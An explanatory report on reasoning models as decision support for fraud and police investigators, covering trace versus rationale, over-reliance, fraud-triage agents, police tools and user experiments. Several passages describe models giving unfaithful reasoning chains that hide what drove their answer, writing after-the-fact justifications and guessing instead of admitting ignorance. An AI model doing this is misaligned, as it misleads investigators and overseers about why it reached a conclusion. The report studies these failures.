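# Reasoning models as decision support for human investigators: over-reliance and the auditing of reasoning

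## What is a reasoning model's output, and what does over-relying on it mean?

A reasoning model is a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, trained to produce intermediate steps before its final answer. These steps make the model better at mathematics, programming and other work with many stages. They also interest people who investigate fraud, crime or intelligence reports, because they give the user more to read than the answer. For example, an investigator who asks a reasoning model whether some bank records point to money laundering gets a conclusion and, often, what looks like the argument for it.

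When an investigator consults a reasoning model, the model serves as decision support, which is software that offers an assessment or recommendation while a person makes the decision. This only works if the person can tell good recommendations from bad ones. Visible reasoning steps might help, since they give the investigator more to check than a verdict alone, but they might also make a weak conclusion look thoroughly worked out. Much depends on what the steps are, because the text the investigator sees is often not the text the model produced while working out its answer.

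### Trace, summary and rationale

A language model generates text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and each token depends on the text before it. A reasoning model generates its working before its answer, so the working can influence the answer. This working is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, define it as the part of the output that precedes the final answer, typically between special markers. They note that it contains plans, expressions of doubt and apparent realisations as well as logical steps, and it reads more like rough notes than a report.

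Many products replace the trace with a summary, which a second model may write. A rationale is a separate justification that the model writes for the reader, either with the answer or after it. Nothing guarantees that a rationale matches the trace. If an investigator later asks why the model flagged an account, the model writes a new explanation, which may be a good argument that played no part in the flagging.

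Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for software developers, gives an example in which a user asks for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The output contains both a summary of the trace and a rationale. The summary tersely lists the name of a method, three divisions and the result. The answer below it introduces the method again and explains it for the reader. The user therefore has two accounts of the working, neither of which is the trace. This hardly matters for arithmetic, because anyone can redo the divisions, but it matters more when the question is whether a customer is a criminal.

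Investigators often cannot tell whether they are reading a trace or a rationale, so this report uses "reasoning chain" for any displayed sequence of steps leading to a conclusion, from either source.

As of late 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all keep the raw trace from the developers who build on their models. Anthropic offers no setting that returns it. Developers can request a summary, which a different model writes, and on current models such as Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 they get no readable reasoning at all unless they ask. OpenAI likewise withholds the raw tokens and includes a summary only on request. Google also outputs summaries alone, and according to Google's *Gemini thinking* the default is to return just the final answer. (Google's guides cover models up to Gemini 3.8; the newer Gemini 4 could differ.)

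By contrast, the V4 models from the Chinese company DeepSeek return the trace itself in a field next to the answer, as DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* describes. Developers can also get raw traces from some models they run on their own machines. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* covers one such model, whose weights anyone can download. An agency that wants to keep complete records of a model's working can therefore use one of these models, but not the hosted models of the three American companies.

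All of this concerns the interfaces that other firms use to build products. Someone using a vendor's case-review tool sees what the vendor chose to request and display, and the companies' own chat apps may show something different.

Anthropic tells developers that its summaries preserve the key ideas of the model's thinking, but a customer who never sees the trace cannot test this. OpenAI says its hidden reasoning usually runs from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, and it gives the customer the exact count but not the text. A customer who sees a count of 20,000 and a two-paragraph summary can tell that a great deal is missing, but not, for example, whether the model considered opposing evidence in the missing part.

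Even a full trace may omit some of the model's reasoning. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), which quotes a TechCrunch report, OpenAI's Astra model was to use a technique, "recurrent depth", that lets it operate outside the usual sequence of steps.

### An invented case

The following case is invented. An investigator at a bank is looking into a small catering firm. The case file, meaning all the evidence available to the investigator, including anything the model did not receive, holds four items:

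- **E1:** nine cash deposits of $9,000 each within three weeks
- **E2:** a wire transfer of $80,000 abroad, made after the deposits
- **E3:** an $80,000 invoice for ovens
- **E4:** a note that summer festivals pay the firm in cash

The bank has to report cash deposits above $10,000 to the authorities. Asked for an assessment, a reasoning model displays this chain:

- **S1:** Each deposit is just under the $10,000 reporting threshold.
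- **S2:** This fits deliberate splitting of deposits.
- **S3:** The recipient of the wire has no trading history.
- **S4:** The bank should therefore escalate the case as laundering.

S3 appears nowhere in the file, and the chain mentions neither E3 nor E4. The second kind of gap is an omission, where the chain leaves out a premise, inference or piece of evidence that the conclusion depends on. The chain alone does not show why it was left out. The investigator may never have given the model the invoice, the model may have had the invoice but not used it, or the model may have discussed it at length in its trace and the summary left that out.

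The case is also ambiguous, meaning that its evidence fits two or more explanations and the true answer may never come out. The deposits add up to $81,000, a little more than the wire. A launderer might deposit criminal cash in amounts too small to report and then move the money abroad. A caterer might bank the takings from a good festival season and buy ovens from a foreign supplier. Neither explanation fits perfectly. Festival takings would rarely come to exactly $9,000 nine times, and a launderer would have needed to get an oven invoice from somewhere. A third explanation is that the money is honest but the owner still kept every deposit under the threshold, perhaps to avoid questions. In that case, the suspicion in S2 is correct and S4 is wrong.

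### Accepting and rejecting

Suppose the investigator accepts the chain and escalates. Whether this was a mistake depends on whether the model was right. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, sort the possibilities in just this way, and their scheme fits in a small table:

| | Human accepts | Human rejects |
|---|---|---|
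| **Model is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **Model is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

Over-reliance is accepting a model's output when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. For the lower right cell, Vasconcelos and colleagues require the person to correct the model's mistake, not just reject its output. Rejecting a wrong answer also corrects it when there are only two possible answers, but when there are more, an investigator could reject "laundering", choose "tax evasion" and still be wrong.

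The table classifies decisions by their outcome, not by how carefully the investigator checked the output. Someone who accepts everything unread is still counted as showing "appropriate reliance" each time the model happens to be right. Less over-reliance is also not always an improvement. If the model is right in 85 of 100 yes-or-no cases, an investigator who accepts every output makes 85 correct decisions and over-relies 15 times. A more cautious colleague accepts 70 of the 85 correct outputs and 5 of the 15 wrong ones. The colleague over-relies only 5 times but under-relies 15 times, and makes 80 correct decisions. Which of them did better depends on how harmful their errors were, since freezing an honest caterer's account does a different harm from letting a money launderer go.

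Automation bias and confirmation bias both push people towards over-reliance. Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over other information, including one's own observations. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek or interpret evidence so that it fits what one already believes. An investigator who already distrusts cash businesses could show both biases in the catering chain case. Vasconcelos and colleagues doubt that these biases fully explain over-reliance. They propose that people weigh the effort of checking an output against the benefit of being right, and accept the output unchecked when checking doesn't seem worth the effort.

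In their own experiments, 731 participants looked for the exit of a maze with suggestions from a simulated AI. The researchers knew where the exit was, so they could count every wrong suggestion that a participant accepted. An investigator with an ambiguous case has no known answer to check against. If the bank escalates the case, closes the caterer's account and passes the matter on, and the authorities drop it a year later, the caterer may have been innocent, or guilty with only thin evidence against them. The investigator knows which column of the table the decision belongs in but never learns which row, because the outcome is consistent with both.

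Mistakes can accumulate unnoticed under these conditions. A hundred accepted outputs that nobody contradicts look much like a hundred correct ones, so the investigator's confidence in the model may grow without good reason. Some apparent feedback is worse than none. If a second reviewer agrees with the escalation after reading the same chain, the agreement adds little, because both people relied on the same text. And if people do weigh the effort of checking against the reward for being right, ambiguity probably weakens the motive to check, because the effort is immediate and the reward may never arrive.

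The definition of over-reliance still holds, but an investigator no longer has a way to apply it to a single case. The nearest available substitute is to ask whether the evidence supports the conclusion. This test is imperfect, because a conclusion that goes well beyond the file can turn out to be true, and careful reasoning from a misleading file can lead to a false one.

### Plausible, supported, faithful

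People praise a model's reasoning in at least three senses, and they often shift from one to another. A chain is plausible when a reader finds it coherent and convincing, which depends on the reader as much as on the text. S3 is plausible because a recipient with no trading history is the kind of detail one expects in a laundering case, so the step is easy to accept without question.

"Supported" is a stricter term. A step is supported if it is in the case file or can be soundly inferred from it. S3 is unsupported because the file contains nothing about the recipient's history. Even if the recipient has no history, the step remains unsupported until someone checks and adds the result to the file.

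A chain is faithful when it reflects what actually produced the model's answer, and a chain can be unfaithful even when every step is well supported. In another invented example, an insurance investigator writes to a model, "We are fairly sure this one is fraud," and attaches a claim for a stolen car. The model recommends a fraud review because the owner reported the theft three weeks late and had raised the insured value a few days before the theft. Both facts are in the file, and both are reasonable grounds for a review. When someone deletes the opening remark and changes nothing else, the model recommends paying the claim. Unless the difference was random variation, the remark changed the answer, and the chain was unfaithful because it never mentioned the remark.

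A chain can also be faithful but unsupported. A model might mistake two people with the same name for one person, write that in its chain, and base its answer on it. This is arguably a better failure for an investigator than the reverse, because the error is visible in the chain and checking dates of birth would expose it.

Researchers have to test by experiment whether real chains are faithful, as in Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). Even a faithful chain may not help a reader understand the model's reasoning or check its answer. Levy and colleagues point out that a text cannot explain how a model reached its conclusion if readers misjudge which steps led to which. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, observe that a trace can be accurate or faithful and still make errors hard for a user to find.

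In casework, an audit is a recorded check of whether a reasoning chain is supported, stable and complete enough to act on. A chain is stable if its conclusion survives changes that should make no difference, such as reordering the documents, and complete if it omits nothing that could change the decision. The definition leaves out faithfulness because an investigator who sees only a summary can seldom establish it, and because a conclusion that the file supports is usable however the model reached it. Faithfulness still matters, though. If the caterer's nationality had tipped the model towards "laundering", a chain about deposit sizes would hide what a supervisor most needed to know, and checking each step against the file would not reveal it.

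## Where do reasoning models help investigators?

Investigators mostly turn to language models because they have more material than they can read. Computer Weekly reports that the largest case on the UK Serious Fraud Office's system holds 48 million documents. Axios' *AI is reshaping police detective work, starting with cold cases* cites a survey in which nearly 70% of investigators said they lacked the time to review all the digital data in their cases. The survey is by Cellebrite, which sells software for searching phones.

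The models do six main jobs, each of which leaves a different decision to the human:

| Task | What the model receives | What it returns | What the human still decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting alerts | A flagged payment and access to account records | A report on the evidence, often with a verdict | Whether to block, report or clear the customer |
| Building timelines | Calls, messages, documents, video | Dated events with links to their sources | Which events matter, and whether the dates are right |
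| Linking records | Statements, phone data and bank records from one case | Names, numbers and patterns that recur | Whether two records really concern the same person |
| Drafting case narratives | An interview recording or a case file | A witness statement or report in the required form | Whether the text is accurate enough to sign |
| Proposing alternative explanations | The whole case file | Other theories or suspects | Which to pursue, and when to stop |
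| Finding gaps | A statement and the elements of the offence | Elements that the statement leaves unproved | Whether to go back to the witness |

Some tools do several jobs, such as a money-laundering triage system that sorts alerts and cites its evidence. The quality of the research varies widely by job. Researchers have measured alert sorting on thousands of cases, but the evidence on proposing alternative explanations is little more than what police chiefs and vendors have told reporters.

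### Sorting fraud alerts

A bank's detection software scores card payments and passes the suspicious ones to an analyst. *FIA Framework* (Shuster, Zloof and colleagues, 2025) describes the Fraud Investigation Assistant (FIA), a system that automates much of what the analyst does next. An earlier version of the paper called it the FAA framework. The system consists of several agents, each running OpenAI's GPT-5 mini with its own instructions and tools.

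An investigation starts from one flagged payment, and a planning agent chooses what to look into. A coding agent then writes and runs a program that pulls the relevant records from the transaction database and plots them, and a vision agent describes the plot. The planning agent then either orders another round or stops. In the paper's example, the payment was made 500 miles from the customer's home, so the system maps the customer's payments over the past week to see whether distant purchases are normal. The map shows two clusters, one near home and one near the suspicious payment, and the planning agent orders a closer look at both places.

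The rounds end when further inquiry seems unlikely to change the assessment. Another agent then writes up all the findings and shortens the write-up to the evidence it rates most important. The analyst receives this short version. A final agent reads the report and labels the payment fraudulent or legitimate.

Shuster and colleagues tested the system on two synthetic datasets, Sparkov and CCTD, with a sample of 500 payments, half of them fraudulent. The full system averaged 6.0 rounds per case on Sparkov and 7.3 on CCTD. Its published accuracy on Sparkov corresponds to catching 246 of 250 frauds and wrongly flagging 6 of 250 honest payments, and the CCTD results were slightly better. A bank's alert queue is unlikely to be half fraud. If only one alert in twenty were fraudulent and the Sparkov error rates held, nearly a third of the payments the system judged fraudulent would be honest.

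In a second test, closer to real use, the researchers sent FIA the 1,500 payments, out of about half a million, on which a conventional fraud detector was least certain. Replacing the detector's labels with FIA's for these payments raised the share of all fraud caught from 68.0% to 74.3% on Sparkov and from 68.7% to 79.0% on CCTD, and also reduced the number of false alarms. The gain came on cases that were hard for the detector but not ambiguous, because every payment had a known label.

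No human analyst took part. The team had no fraud expert, so they had Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro rate each piece of evidence on a five-point scale. The two models rated all of it relevant and logically consistent with the rest of the report, about 72% as having a strong effect on suspicion, and 65–76% as new information. These ratings are weaker than they look, because an invented detail could also be consistent with the rest of the report. The models also rated the full write-up rather than the shortened version an analyst would read, so their scores can't be used to judge whether the last cut removed something important.

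*Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (Sharma, 2026) reports a much less favourable result. It tested an investigation agent on 60 synthetic mobile-money payments, half of them fraudulent, that were difficult for an ordinary statistical classifier. The classifier alone got 43 right when scores of 0.5 or higher were counted as fraud. The agent got 39 right, although it could see the classifier's score, the factors behind it, the links between accounts and similar past payments. It overruled the classifier eight times and was wrong in six of those cases, with a coherent rationale each time.

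In all eight reversals, the agent cleared a payment the classifier had flagged because the payment resembled the nearest known honest payment more closely than the nearest known fraud. In one case, the agent wrote in its rationale that the classifier's score was the strongest piece of evidence but cleared the payment anyway, and the payment was fraudulent. The agent could also have passed cases to a human, but it never did in 60 investigations.

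Sharma tested one run of Llama 3.3 70B, an older model without reasoning training, and the difference of four answers out of 60 is small. FIA could also write its own queries to the transaction database, while Sharma's agent could only look up information from the classifier it was meant to improve on and the data that classifier used. An agent probably helps more when it can fetch evidence that the classifier has not already used.

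### Tests with analysts and tests on stored data

Neither study included human analysts, which is typical. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (Gabani, 2026) reviewed 49 sources up to May 2026, with a spot check in July. None of the 18 sources on fraud and investigation reported time or dollar cost per decision, or calibration, meaning whether a system's stated probabilities match how often it is right. Most reported accuracy on stored data, gains in document retrieval, or case studies.

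Gabani credits three of the 18 with evidence from humans or users. One is FIA, but its raters were other models in the current version of the paper. Another is an experiment that showed 750 people phishing warnings with explanations written by a model or by hand. It measured whether they clicked and how much they trusted the warning, which has little to do with judging a case. The third, a study of telecom fraud, included a comparison with reviewers. So at most one of the 18 tested a system against people doing something like an investigator's job.

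Co-Investigator AI, which drafts narratives for anti-money-laundering teams, and CASE, which collects intelligence on scams, are two of the more ambitious systems, but neither is among the three. Another study had a model judge networks of synthetic transactions and write reasoning described as analyst-style, but did not compare the results with any analyst's. As a remedy, Gabani proposes a controlled experiment to measure whether case summaries change reviewers' accuracy, speed, disagreement and over-reliance.

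Banks may have run such experiments privately, because publishing the details of a fraud system can, as Gabani points out, help fraudsters get round it. But an agency deciding whether to buy a tool cannot rely on tests it has never seen.

### Detectives' trials of Longeye and Closure

Police, by contrast, have tried their tools on live cases with very little measurement of how well they work. Two American start-ups, Longeye and Closure, sell software that transcribes, translates and labels the jail calls, interviews, photographs and phone data that detectives load from a case, so that they can search all of it at once. Longeye also produces timelines, maps and spreadsheets. It draws only on the files that police upload, and it links each piece of analysis to its source. The detective still has to open the source and judge what it proves.

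Press coverage of the two products does not identify their underlying models, so the products may not use reasoning models in the strict sense. The detective also reads something closer to search results than to a reasoning chain.

Detectives who use reasoning models are enthusiastic about them. In *Detectives test out a potential crime-fighting partner*, published in The Indiana Lawyer, The Washington Post interviews several users of Longeye. Lauren Cunningham, a detective in Oklahoma City, used to spend about 20 hours a week monitoring murder suspects' jail calls and now spends less than five. A colleague had the tool translate ten calls into English and found a confession, and a child rape case that was heading for trial will now probably end in a plea agreement. Anchorage, Alaska, has a five-year, $375,000 contract with Closure. Its police chief, Sean Case, told Axios that the software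 gets detectives up to speed on an old case file in hours instead of weeks.

The largest figures come from vendors. Guillaume Delépine, Longeye's chief executive, claims that it did about 34 years of detective work in a few months of 2026, across 25 million files and 35 agencies. The Indiana Lawyer cites no independent check of this figure, and notes that the courts have yet to decide most of the cases in which police used Longeye. The individual successes are more concrete, because a recording can be checked for a confession. But users and vendors would naturally mention these cases, and a call that the tool wrongly passed over would go unreported.

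Cunningham saves hours by no longer listening to calls. If a suspect describes a killing in slang that the tool misses, perhaps nobody will hear it. Calder, Oswald and colleagues (2026) argue in *Responsible AI in criminal justice* that software that searches video for a "person on a bicycle" may miss some frames, but if police would otherwise have searched nothing, anything it finds is a gain. By the same argument, Anchorage takes a smaller risk when it uses Closure on cases that it would have dropped for lack of staff. Where a tool replaces a person who used to listen, someone should regularly check a sample of what it did not flag.

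The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, planned two evaluations that might have supplied better evidence. *Evaluation of AI assistants for policing*, due in March 2026, covers two forces' use of CoPA, an assistant that answers officers' questions about law and procedure from approved sources. *Review and process evaluation of AI digital investigation tools*, due that April, covers software that links and organises case data. By early December 2026, the College did not appear to have released results from either.

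The second study would not settle the question anyway, because its plan is only to review existing documents, study how forces introduced the tools, and work out how to measure their impact later. In the plan, the College says that most of the forces' own evaluations suggest productivity gains, and that more robust work on impact is still needed.

### Drafting, alternatives and gaps

The use of these tools for drafting has been independently evaluated. Hertfordshire Constabulary, a police force north of London, tried a tool called ADA in video interviews with victims of domestic abuse. ADA transcribes the recording and drafts a witness statement in two or three minutes, along with a risk-assessment form and a handover summary. The officer checks the draft and agrees on a final text with the witness, who signs it. The officer also makes the final risk assessment.

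Walley and Glasspoole-Bird (2025), in *An Evaluation of the Pilot Application of Artificial Intelligence to Witness Statement*, interviewed users and compared ADA's statements with ones officers had written. ADA made few grammatical errors but was poor at giving a clear account of a specific incident. It also wrote in an academic style with words witnesses seldom use, a serious fault in a document meant to record the witness's own voice. Its drafts contained small errors, omissions and inventions. One described a woman as having "average height and brown hair" when nobody had described her in the interview.

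ADA helped people who found statements hard to write, but experienced officers wrote better ones, and extra checking used up some of the time saved. These findings concern version 1; a completely revised version was ready for trial by March 2025, and current models are much stronger than those available then. Checking may still take time even if the errors disappear, because an officer has to read each draft closely to know whether it contains any.

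Closure is the clearest police example of a tool that suggests alternative explanations. After processing the evidence, it can suggest other theories and suspects, which Case told Axios helps detectives resolve open questions before trial and reduces surprises in court. That may well be true, but a detective who reads an alternative to rebut it has already settled on a suspect. In the catering case, a model that proposed an honest source for the cash would help only if the investigator was prepared to drop the laundering theory. Axios gives no figures on how often Closure's suggestions have changed the direction of a case.

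Finding gaps in a witness statement is a more modest use. Each criminal offence has elements that the prosecution must prove, which British police call "points to prove". A model can compare the statement with the list of these points and return the points that the statement leaves open. ADA also displays points to prove, but it produces nothing until the interview has ended, so it cannot prompt the officer to ask a missing question while the interview is still under way. An investigator can quickly check a reported gap by rereading the statement, but finding a gap the model missed takes much more work because the investigator has to go through the whole list by hand.

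### Fifteen tasks and seventeen risks

In a March 2026 study, Calder and colleagues list 15 policing tasks that they expect language models could take on in England and Wales within five years, including statement drafting and gap-finding. One task is in community policing (answering officers' questions about policy), five are in intelligence work, eight are in investigation and one is at the charging stage. The intelligence tasks are mostly summarising, searching and redacting. The investigation tasks mainly involve interviews, such as transcribing them, translating them and finding where witnesses corroborate each other.

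They then identify 17 risks and illustrate them with 42 examples:

| Source of risk | Risks |
|---|---|
| Outputs | Omissions and additions; inaccuracy; outdated information; unsuitable style; misread dialect and idiom; social and cultural bias; uncertain status of drafts |
| Inputs | Badly designed prompts; attacks through prompts; leaks to third parties |
| Evaluation | No agreed right answer; no agreed tests |
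| Engineering | Unreliable tools; unrecorded versions and settings; vendors who disappear; tools that feed one another; no suitable expert witness |

Calder and colleagues follow each error on their list through the courts, which sets the list apart from a general catalogue of AI risks. An invented detail in a statement can make a weak case look strong enough to charge. It can also make a strong case fail, because the defence can use the discrepancy to attack an honest witness. Even a corrected error can harm a case, since the faulty draft should go on the schedule of unused material, where the defence may find it. If several officers run their accounts of one incident through the same model, the statements may come out nearly identical and look like collusion.

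When a defendant pleads guilty, no trial tests the evidence, so a false detail in a witness statement could pass into the case summary and then influence the sentence. West Midlands Police, a British force, has already had trouble from relying on false output after an officer used Microsoft's Copilot.

The study does not estimate how often any of this happens, and Calder and colleagues acknowledge that they paid little attention to benefits. It does not show whether a tool would do more harm than good, and is best used as a checklist for an agency about to adopt one.

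### How often models guess, and which to choose

The choice of model affects at least one of these risks, that of invented facts. In autumn 2026 Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests AI models, measured how often leading models guess when they do not know the answer. Its "hallucination rate" covers only the questions a model failed to answer correctly, and is the share of those on which it gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that it did not know. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, from October, reports rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort, and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, from November, reports 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort.

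These rates are the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not get right, rather than among all its answers. Suppose one model answers 80 out of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrong on 59% of the rest, giving about 12 wrong answers. Another answers only 60 correctly but guesses wrong on 11% of the rest, giving about 4. An investigator may prefer the second model even though it gets fewer questions right, because someone will look up a fact that it leaves blank, whereas a wrong answer may go straight into the file. In the catering case, the claim that the recipient of the wire had no trading history could have been this kind of guess.

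For questions that go beyond the case file, such as who owns a company or what a statute requires, these results favour the two Gemini models. The results show much less about work within a file, because recalling a fact is a different skill from reading 3,000 pages of bank records without mixing up two accounts. An agency can run its own test of the second skill on closed cases, by asking each candidate model questions that the files do not answer and counting how often it answers anyway. An agency that buys a finished product should ask which model and settings the vendor uses, and repeat the test when these change.

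### Where help is best documented

The strongest evidence comes from tasks where someone can check the output against something outside the model. For example, FIA's labels could be compared with known outcomes, and a detective who gets a translated confession can have an interpreter listen to the call. Help with drafting is best documented for people who write poorly. Police Professional's *Safeguards can't keep up with AI in policing* describes British research that found AI useful for transcription, redaction and crime analysis, but only where forces had matched a carefully designed tool to a clearly defined problem and evaluated it properly. The research also found that human review of AI output is often only a formality.

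Almost all the evidence that AI benefits police work concerns time saved, which is also the basis of the official case for AI. The National Police Chiefs' Council's *AI centre for policing will help catch more criminals quicker* (2026) says a new £115 million centre should lead to AI doing more than 6 million hours of work a year, as much as 3,000 officers do. Bland, in *Beyond Responsible AI*, objects that a tool can save time and still weaken decisions, and says nobody is systematically asking whether these tools improve investigative outcomes. In Parliament, the Home Affairs Committee opened an inquiry on 25 November into whether police technologies deliver their intended benefits (*New inquiry*, 2026).

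There is reasonable evidence that these tools save investigators time, though much of it comes from users, and only the Hertfordshire evaluation looked closely at the time spent checking the tools' output. There is no comparable evidence that they improve an investigator's judgement. FIA improved the labels on stored payments, but that result covers only the software's performance on its own. Neither the fraud studies nor the police trials had working investigators judge the same cases with and without a model's help.

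## Does seeing the reasoning improve people's decisions?

Outside fraud and policing, researchers have compared people's decisions with and without a model's reasoning, though mostly among members of the public. In a typical experiment, everyone gets the same recommendations, but only some participants see the reasoning. Useful reasoning should make people accept more of the model's right recommendations without accepting more of its wrong ones. Higher overall agreement with the model doesn't show this, so most of these experiments include wrong recommendations on purpose.

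### Knowing something the model does not

The experiment closest to an investigator's position is about hiring. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) had 752 people play hiring managers. They recruited the participants on Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Most of the other experiments described here also used Prolific.

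Each participant judged 40 candidates scored from 1 to 5 on education, experience and personality fit. A formula based on all three scores determined the correct decision, with personality fit counting most. Participants had to infer the employer's preferences from ten past decisions. For the first 20 candidates, they saw only education and experience. For the other 20, they also saw personality fit, which represented what a manager learns by meeting someone. The model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, received only education and experience for all 40, and the researchers told participants that it lacked the personality score. The researchers set the formula so that the model would outperform people who had the same two scores, and people who had all three would outperform the model.

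Participants first decided alone, then saw the model's recommendation and decided again. They earned 7.5 cents for each correct decision and got no feedback between candidates. One group saw only a message that the AI was thinking. Another read one paragraph of reasoning, and a third read three paragraphs, each giving a different reason for the same recommendation.

| | No reasoning | One reason | Three reasons |
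|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the model, same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the model, private score added | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Accuracy gained from the private score | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

All three groups relied less on the model when they had information it lacked. But agreement with the model fell by 11.5 points among people who saw no reasoning, and by only about 9 points among those who saw some. Showing one reason had about the same effect on agreement as showing three.

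The effect is small, at four extra percentage points of agreement, or about one more candidate in 25. Any effect is still surprising, because participants had already made up their minds, lost money when they wrongly deferred, and knew exactly what the model was missing.

Chen and colleagues also report that reasoning slightly improved decisions when people and model had the same information. People who read three reasons therefore started from a higher level, which explains part of the difference between the 18.2- and 15.0-point gains from the private score. They were still less accurate once they had the private score, but by less than 3.2 points.

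Participants read a rewritten version of Gemini's trace. The researchers prompted a model to turn the raw trace into first-person reasons for the final decision, in the style of thinking aloud. The result is closer to a rationale, and a raw trace with its doubts and changes of direction might have a different effect. One of the texts concerned a candidate who scored 1 for education and 3 for experience. The reason given was that the employer had once rejected someone with the same experience and a much better education. This is a fair inference from the past decisions, and its only flaw is that it leaves out personality fit, which the model had no information about.

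An investigator who has met the witness is in a similar position. Suppose the investigator in the catering case has spoken to the festival organiser, who said she pays caterers a flat $9,000 in cash for each event. The investigator believed her because she answered readily and in detail. Her account would explain why each deposit is just under the reporting threshold. But the investigator has not written up the interview, so the model's chain still includes the points that the deposits are just under the threshold and that this fits deliberate splitting. Both points are true, but neither bears on whether the organiser was honest. If the hiring result carries over, an investigator who reads the chain will still give the interview a little less weight than one who sees only the word "escalate".

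The investigator could type up the interview and ask the model again, but this would not convey the impression the organiser made as easily as what she said. That impression may not deserve much weight, though. The researchers designed the experiment so that personality fit was the best predictor, whereas an investigator's sense that a witness is honest can be wrong. If reading the reasoning weakens a bad hunch, the decision may improve. The result is most worrying when the investigator has reliable private knowledge, such as a fact remembered from another case.

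### Right answers and wrong answers

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) measured separately how people responded to right and wrong recommendations, which the hiring experiment does not show. They gave 308 people obscure questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. An invented model called Theta answered each question, wrongly half the time, and sometimes added a paragraph of explanation. The researchers had prepared the text in advance, mainly with GPT-4o.

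Explanations raised people's agreement with right answers from 67.2% to 78.2%, and with wrong answers from 78.2% to 82.8%. People agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Links to sources, by contrast, reduced agreement with wrong answers.

The explanations also made people less likely to say they would ask a follow-up question. When the answer was wrong, 65.3% of participants said they would ask one if they saw the answer alone, compared with 27.6% if it came with an explanation. The drop was about as large for right answers. For an investigator, this may matter more than a few points of agreement, because follow-up questions are one of the main ways to discover that a first answer was wrong.

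In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain income. GPT-4o also predicted each case, and was right roughly 70% of the time. A quarter of the participants saw only GPT-4o's prediction, while the others also read an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. All participants learned after each case whether they had been right.

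People followed the model more often when they read an explanation. The effect was clearest for the neutral style, while the extreme style seemed to put some people off. Accuracy did not change detectably in any group. An analysis not planned in advance suggests why. People who saw only the prediction followed it more often when it was right than when it was wrong, so they had some sense of when to trust it. Explanations weakened this sense, because much of the extra agreement was with wrong predictions.

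Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Text to Trust*, found no clear effect. Some of their 284 participants predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, which is closer to criminal justice than most of these tasks, and the rest predicted incomes. A conventional statistical model gave them recommendations, which were right 62% of the time on reoffending and 76% on income. GPT-4 then wrote a short analysis of how each fact about the person supported the recommendation, for example that a felony charge made reoffending more likely. Showing people these analyses, either one at a time or all together, did not significantly change their accuracy, over-reliance or under-reliance.

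That experiment had only 40 to 61 people per group, so it could have missed a moderate effect. But there is also good reason to expect little benefit, because the researchers had instructed GPT-4 to explain whatever the statistical model recommended. GPT-4 would have argued just as fluently for the opposite recommendation, so its explanations couldn't help anyone tell which recommendations were wrong. The same applies when an investigator asks a model to justify a flag after the fact.

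Raw traces may be more informative, because the model writes them before it settles on an answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested them on people who had finished high school. Each participant saw eight hard mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from DeepSeek's R1 model. Four answers were right and four were wrong, and participants had to say whether each one was right.

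| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Raw trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Rationale arguing for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and rationales make people accept answers whether or not they are correct. Their figures support this for rationales but hardly for traces. People who read the trace accepted many more right answers and no more wrong ones, which is what one would hope for. (Another group, which read arguments both for and against the answer, accepted the fewest wrong answers.)

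This is limited evidence because each group had only 25 people. Each percentage is based on about 100 judgements, so a difference of 15 points could be due in large part to chance. Even people who saw the full trace accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

### Judgements with no known answer

All these tasks had a correct answer, but an ambiguous case may never have one. *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, reports an experiment on real decisions with no correct answer. It took place during the 2024 global health competition run by MIT Solve, an organisation that funds projects with a social purpose. In the first round, 72 experts and 156 community screeners decided which of 48 proposals should go forward. Each screener worked under two of three conditions: no AI, a pass or fail recommendation from GPT-4, or a recommendation with a rationale.

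Screeners with AI help were 9 percentage points more likely to reject a proposal than those without it. When a recommendation was based on subjective criteria, which call for personal judgement, screeners followed it 12 percentage points more often if it came with a rationale. The rationale made no difference to how they treated recommendations based on objective criteria, meaning measurable facts.

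The experiment used GPT-4, which is now an old model. It also could not show whether the rationales made decisions better or worse, because nobody knows which proposals deserved to fail. The screeners may have followed good advice. But the difference between measurable criteria and matters of judgement is important for casework. A screener can look up a measurable fact in the proposal, with or without a rationale, but on a matter of judgement they have little except their own opinion to weigh against a well-written argument.

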